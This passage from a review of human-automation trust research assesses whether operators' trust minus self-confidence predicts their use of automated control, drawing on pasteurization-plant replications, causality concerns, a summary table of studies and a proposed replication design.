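A low correlation for trust alone doesn't contradict the rule, because the rule compares trust with self-confidence. In Patton's ship experiment, trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) correlated with use at .32, and the two ratings correlated with each other at about .2. If people had weighed them equally, trust alone should have correlated with use at about .20. The review's average is only a little lower. Lee and See had already argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. The review does rule out using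 trust ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, or the reverse.

### Rebuilding the pasteurization plant

At the University of Tsukuba in Japan, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's milk plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Participants heated raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees. They controlled the heater by hand and could set the pump to manual or automatic. The pump could respond accurately, respond 10% too strongly or vary at random. Its display could also be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which gave nine versions of the plant.

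Twelve male students took part in the first plant experiment. Jieun Lee dropped three who let the plant crash and analysed 36 runs from each of the other nine. Trust correlated with use of the automatic pump at .31 (p < .001), but that p-value is valid only if the 324 runs were independent. If the effective sample is nine people, the true correlation could be from about −.45 to .81.

There was also very little switching between manual and automatic control. Three of the nine participants ran the pump only by hand, and three ran it only in automatic. The group average implies that the other three used automatic about 92% of the time. The correlation of .31 must therefore come mostly from differences between people. When the display varied at random, average trust fell from 83 to 75 out of 100, but use of the automatic pump fell only from about 65% to 63%.

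These operators used the automatic pump far more than Muir and Moray's had (64% of the time, compared with 12%). Lee suggested that the difficulty of manual control had lowered their self-confidence. He then measured self-confidence in another plant experiment with 12 engineering students. Two crashed the plant, which left ten people with nine runs each. This time the correlation between trust and use was only .09.

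Jieun Lee also sorted the 90 runs by whether trust was higher or lower than self-confidence:

| T − SC | Runs | Time in automatic | Manual pump adjustments per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Zero | 8 | 18% | 22 |
| Below zero | 49 | 25% | 45 |

Automatic use differed by six percentage points in the direction the rule predicts, but this difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs. Even if every run were independent, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way. The difference in manual adjustments is more convincing. Jieun Lee calls the pattern clear evidence that people who trust themselves more prefer manual control, but ten people are too few to support such a strong conclusion.

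Excluding the students who crashed the plant may also have weakened the test. In Lee and Moray's plant, some operators kept using manual control until the plant failed. Such operators are the best evidence of manual bias, and this exclusion would remove them from the data.

FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one failed replication of Muir and Moray's study, the published version of the first Tsukuba plant experiment. The failure mainly concerns how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended first on faith in the machine's future performance, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the rebuilt plant, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The original claim that faults lower trust held for faults in the display but not clearly for faults in the pump's response. The replication shouldn't count as a failure of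 the trust versus self-confidence rule, because it did not measure self-confidence. The experiment with engineering students measured self-confidence, but Jieun Lee did not fit John Lee's time-series model to the results.

### Whether the ratings cause the choice

Even a large and repeatable correlation between trust and use would not show that people use automation because they trust it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that using automation can lead people to trust it, because they want to trust what they depend on.

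Using an aid may itself raise trust relative to self-confidence (T − SC), which is hard to rule out because plant operators and Patton's participants gave their ratings after choosing. Suppose half of the participants use an aid, and using it raises their T − SC by two thirds of a standard deviation. Ratings collected afterwards would then correlate with use at about .32, as in Patton's third experiment, even if trust and self-confidence had played no part in the choice. That would be a large shift, but a smaller one would still make the rule seem to predict use better than it does.

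Researchers who follow people over time can compare each rating with the next choice instead of the previous one. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people tend to repeat their choices. Someone who used the automation on trial 10 may trust it more afterwards and use it again on trial 11 out of habit. A fault can also lower an operator's trust and, separately, lead them to take over because an alarm sounds or they are told to.

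Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning the automation's reliability. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. If both figures are percentages of the full scale, one extra point of trust out of ten would go with about five percentage points more reliance. For someone about equally likely to rely on the automation or not, and whose self-confidence stays constant, that implies a b of about 0.2, far below the illustrative operator's 0.8. This conversion is rough, and most of the studies in the review concern advice. The conversion also assumes that reliability affects reliance only through trust. If people respond directly to the errors they remember, the effect of trust is even smaller.

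There is less experimental evidence for self-confidence than for trust. De Vries and colleagues changed self-confidence by introducing manual errors, Kantowitz and colleagues by using a familiar city, and Patton by adding ships. Each manipulation also changed how well people could do the task or how much the automation could help them, and either change could have directly affected whether they chose to use the automation.

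### The main tests side by side

| Study | Task | Participants | Automation | Was T − SC tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray | Milk plant | Two groups of 6 | Discretionary | No, trust only | Correlations of −.16 and .71 |
| Lee and Moray, 1992 | Juice plant | 18 | Discretionary | No, suggested afterwards | Trust alone: −.17 to −.23 |
| John Lee, 1992 | Juice plant | Operators with many trials each | Discretionary | Both ratings, with personal biases | 60.9% to 86.5% of variance |
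| Riley | Sorting characters | Students and pilots | Discretionary | Partly | Self-confidence influenced use |
| Lewandowsky and colleagues | Plant with a human or automated partner | Plant operators | Discretionary | No, trust and allocation | Weaker link with a supposed human |
| De Vries and colleagues | Route planning | People with 6 free choices each | Discretionary | Yes | Fitted the rule; manual errors had little effect on choice |
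| Kantowitz and colleagues | Simulated driving | 48 drivers | Advisory | Only as group averages | Higher T − SC and smaller losses in the unfamiliar city |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Inspecting products | 80 students | Advisory | Ratings tested separately | Trust .31; self-confidence no clear link |
| Patton, first experiment | Warehouse | About 143 students | Discretionary | Yes | Lowest T − SC among people who never used the alert |
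| Patton, second experiment | Hostile ship | 50 adults | Discretionary | Yes | .27 (p = .06) |
| Patton, third experiment | Hostile ship | 86 adults | Discretionary | Yes | .32 |
| Williams and colleagues | Penguin game | 340 adults | Discretionary | Yes | Little better than guessing |
| Jieun Lee, first plant experiment | Milk plant | 9 students | Discretionary | No, trust only | .31 |
| Jieun Lee, engineering students | Milk plant | 10 students | Discretionary | By sign only | 31% use above zero, 25% below |
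| Ranes and colleagues | Four aviation tasks | 17 army aviators | Discretionary | No, trust only | Trust did not predict use |
| Chong and colleagues | Chess puzzles | 100 adults | Advisory | Ratings tested separately | Only self-confidence mattered |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Planning events | 200 adults | Advisory, on request | Ratings tested separately | Both mattered, about equally |

Most studies that tested T − SC directly found an effect in the predicted direction. Outside the plant, the two correlations with use are around .3. An effect of that size is noticeable across many people but leaves most differences between individuals unexplained. The plant percentages are much higher, but no other row reports the same kind of analysis.

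### What an adequate replication would need

A good replication would have the same people do two tasks, such as running a plant and planning routes, in random order, with perhaps 30 choices in each. The researchers would first adjust the tasks until manual and automatic control worked about equally well and most people in a pilot study used both, so that there was some switching to explain. They would also randomise the starting mode and keep the data from people who crash the plant.

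Participants would rate their trust and self-confidence before a random half of their choices, so the researchers could compare behaviour with and without the ratings. The researchers would vary the automation's faults at random and separately change self-confidence with truthful feedback.

For person i on trial j, the analysis could use this model:

log-odds of automation = a_i + b_W(D_ij − D̄_i) + b_B D̄_i + hU_i,j−1

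D_ij is person i's trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) before the choice, and D̄_i is that person's average. The coefficients b_W and b_B measure the link between this difference and the choice within people and between people, respectively. U is 1 if the person used the automation on the previous trial and 0 if not, so its coefficient h measures habit. a_i is the personal bias.

The number of participants the researchers need depends on the comparison between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .32, they would need about 75 people, or about 350 if the correlation is .15. The larger sample is safer because published correlations tend to be too high when studies are small.

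Before collecting data, the researchers would state how much the ratings must improve predictions over a model with only bias and habit. They would then estimate b_W in the plant and use it, unchanged, to predict the same people's choices in route planning. If b_W is positive in both tasks, the direction of the effect generalizes. If the plant estimate predicts the route choices about as well as one fitted to them, the strength of the effect generalizes too.
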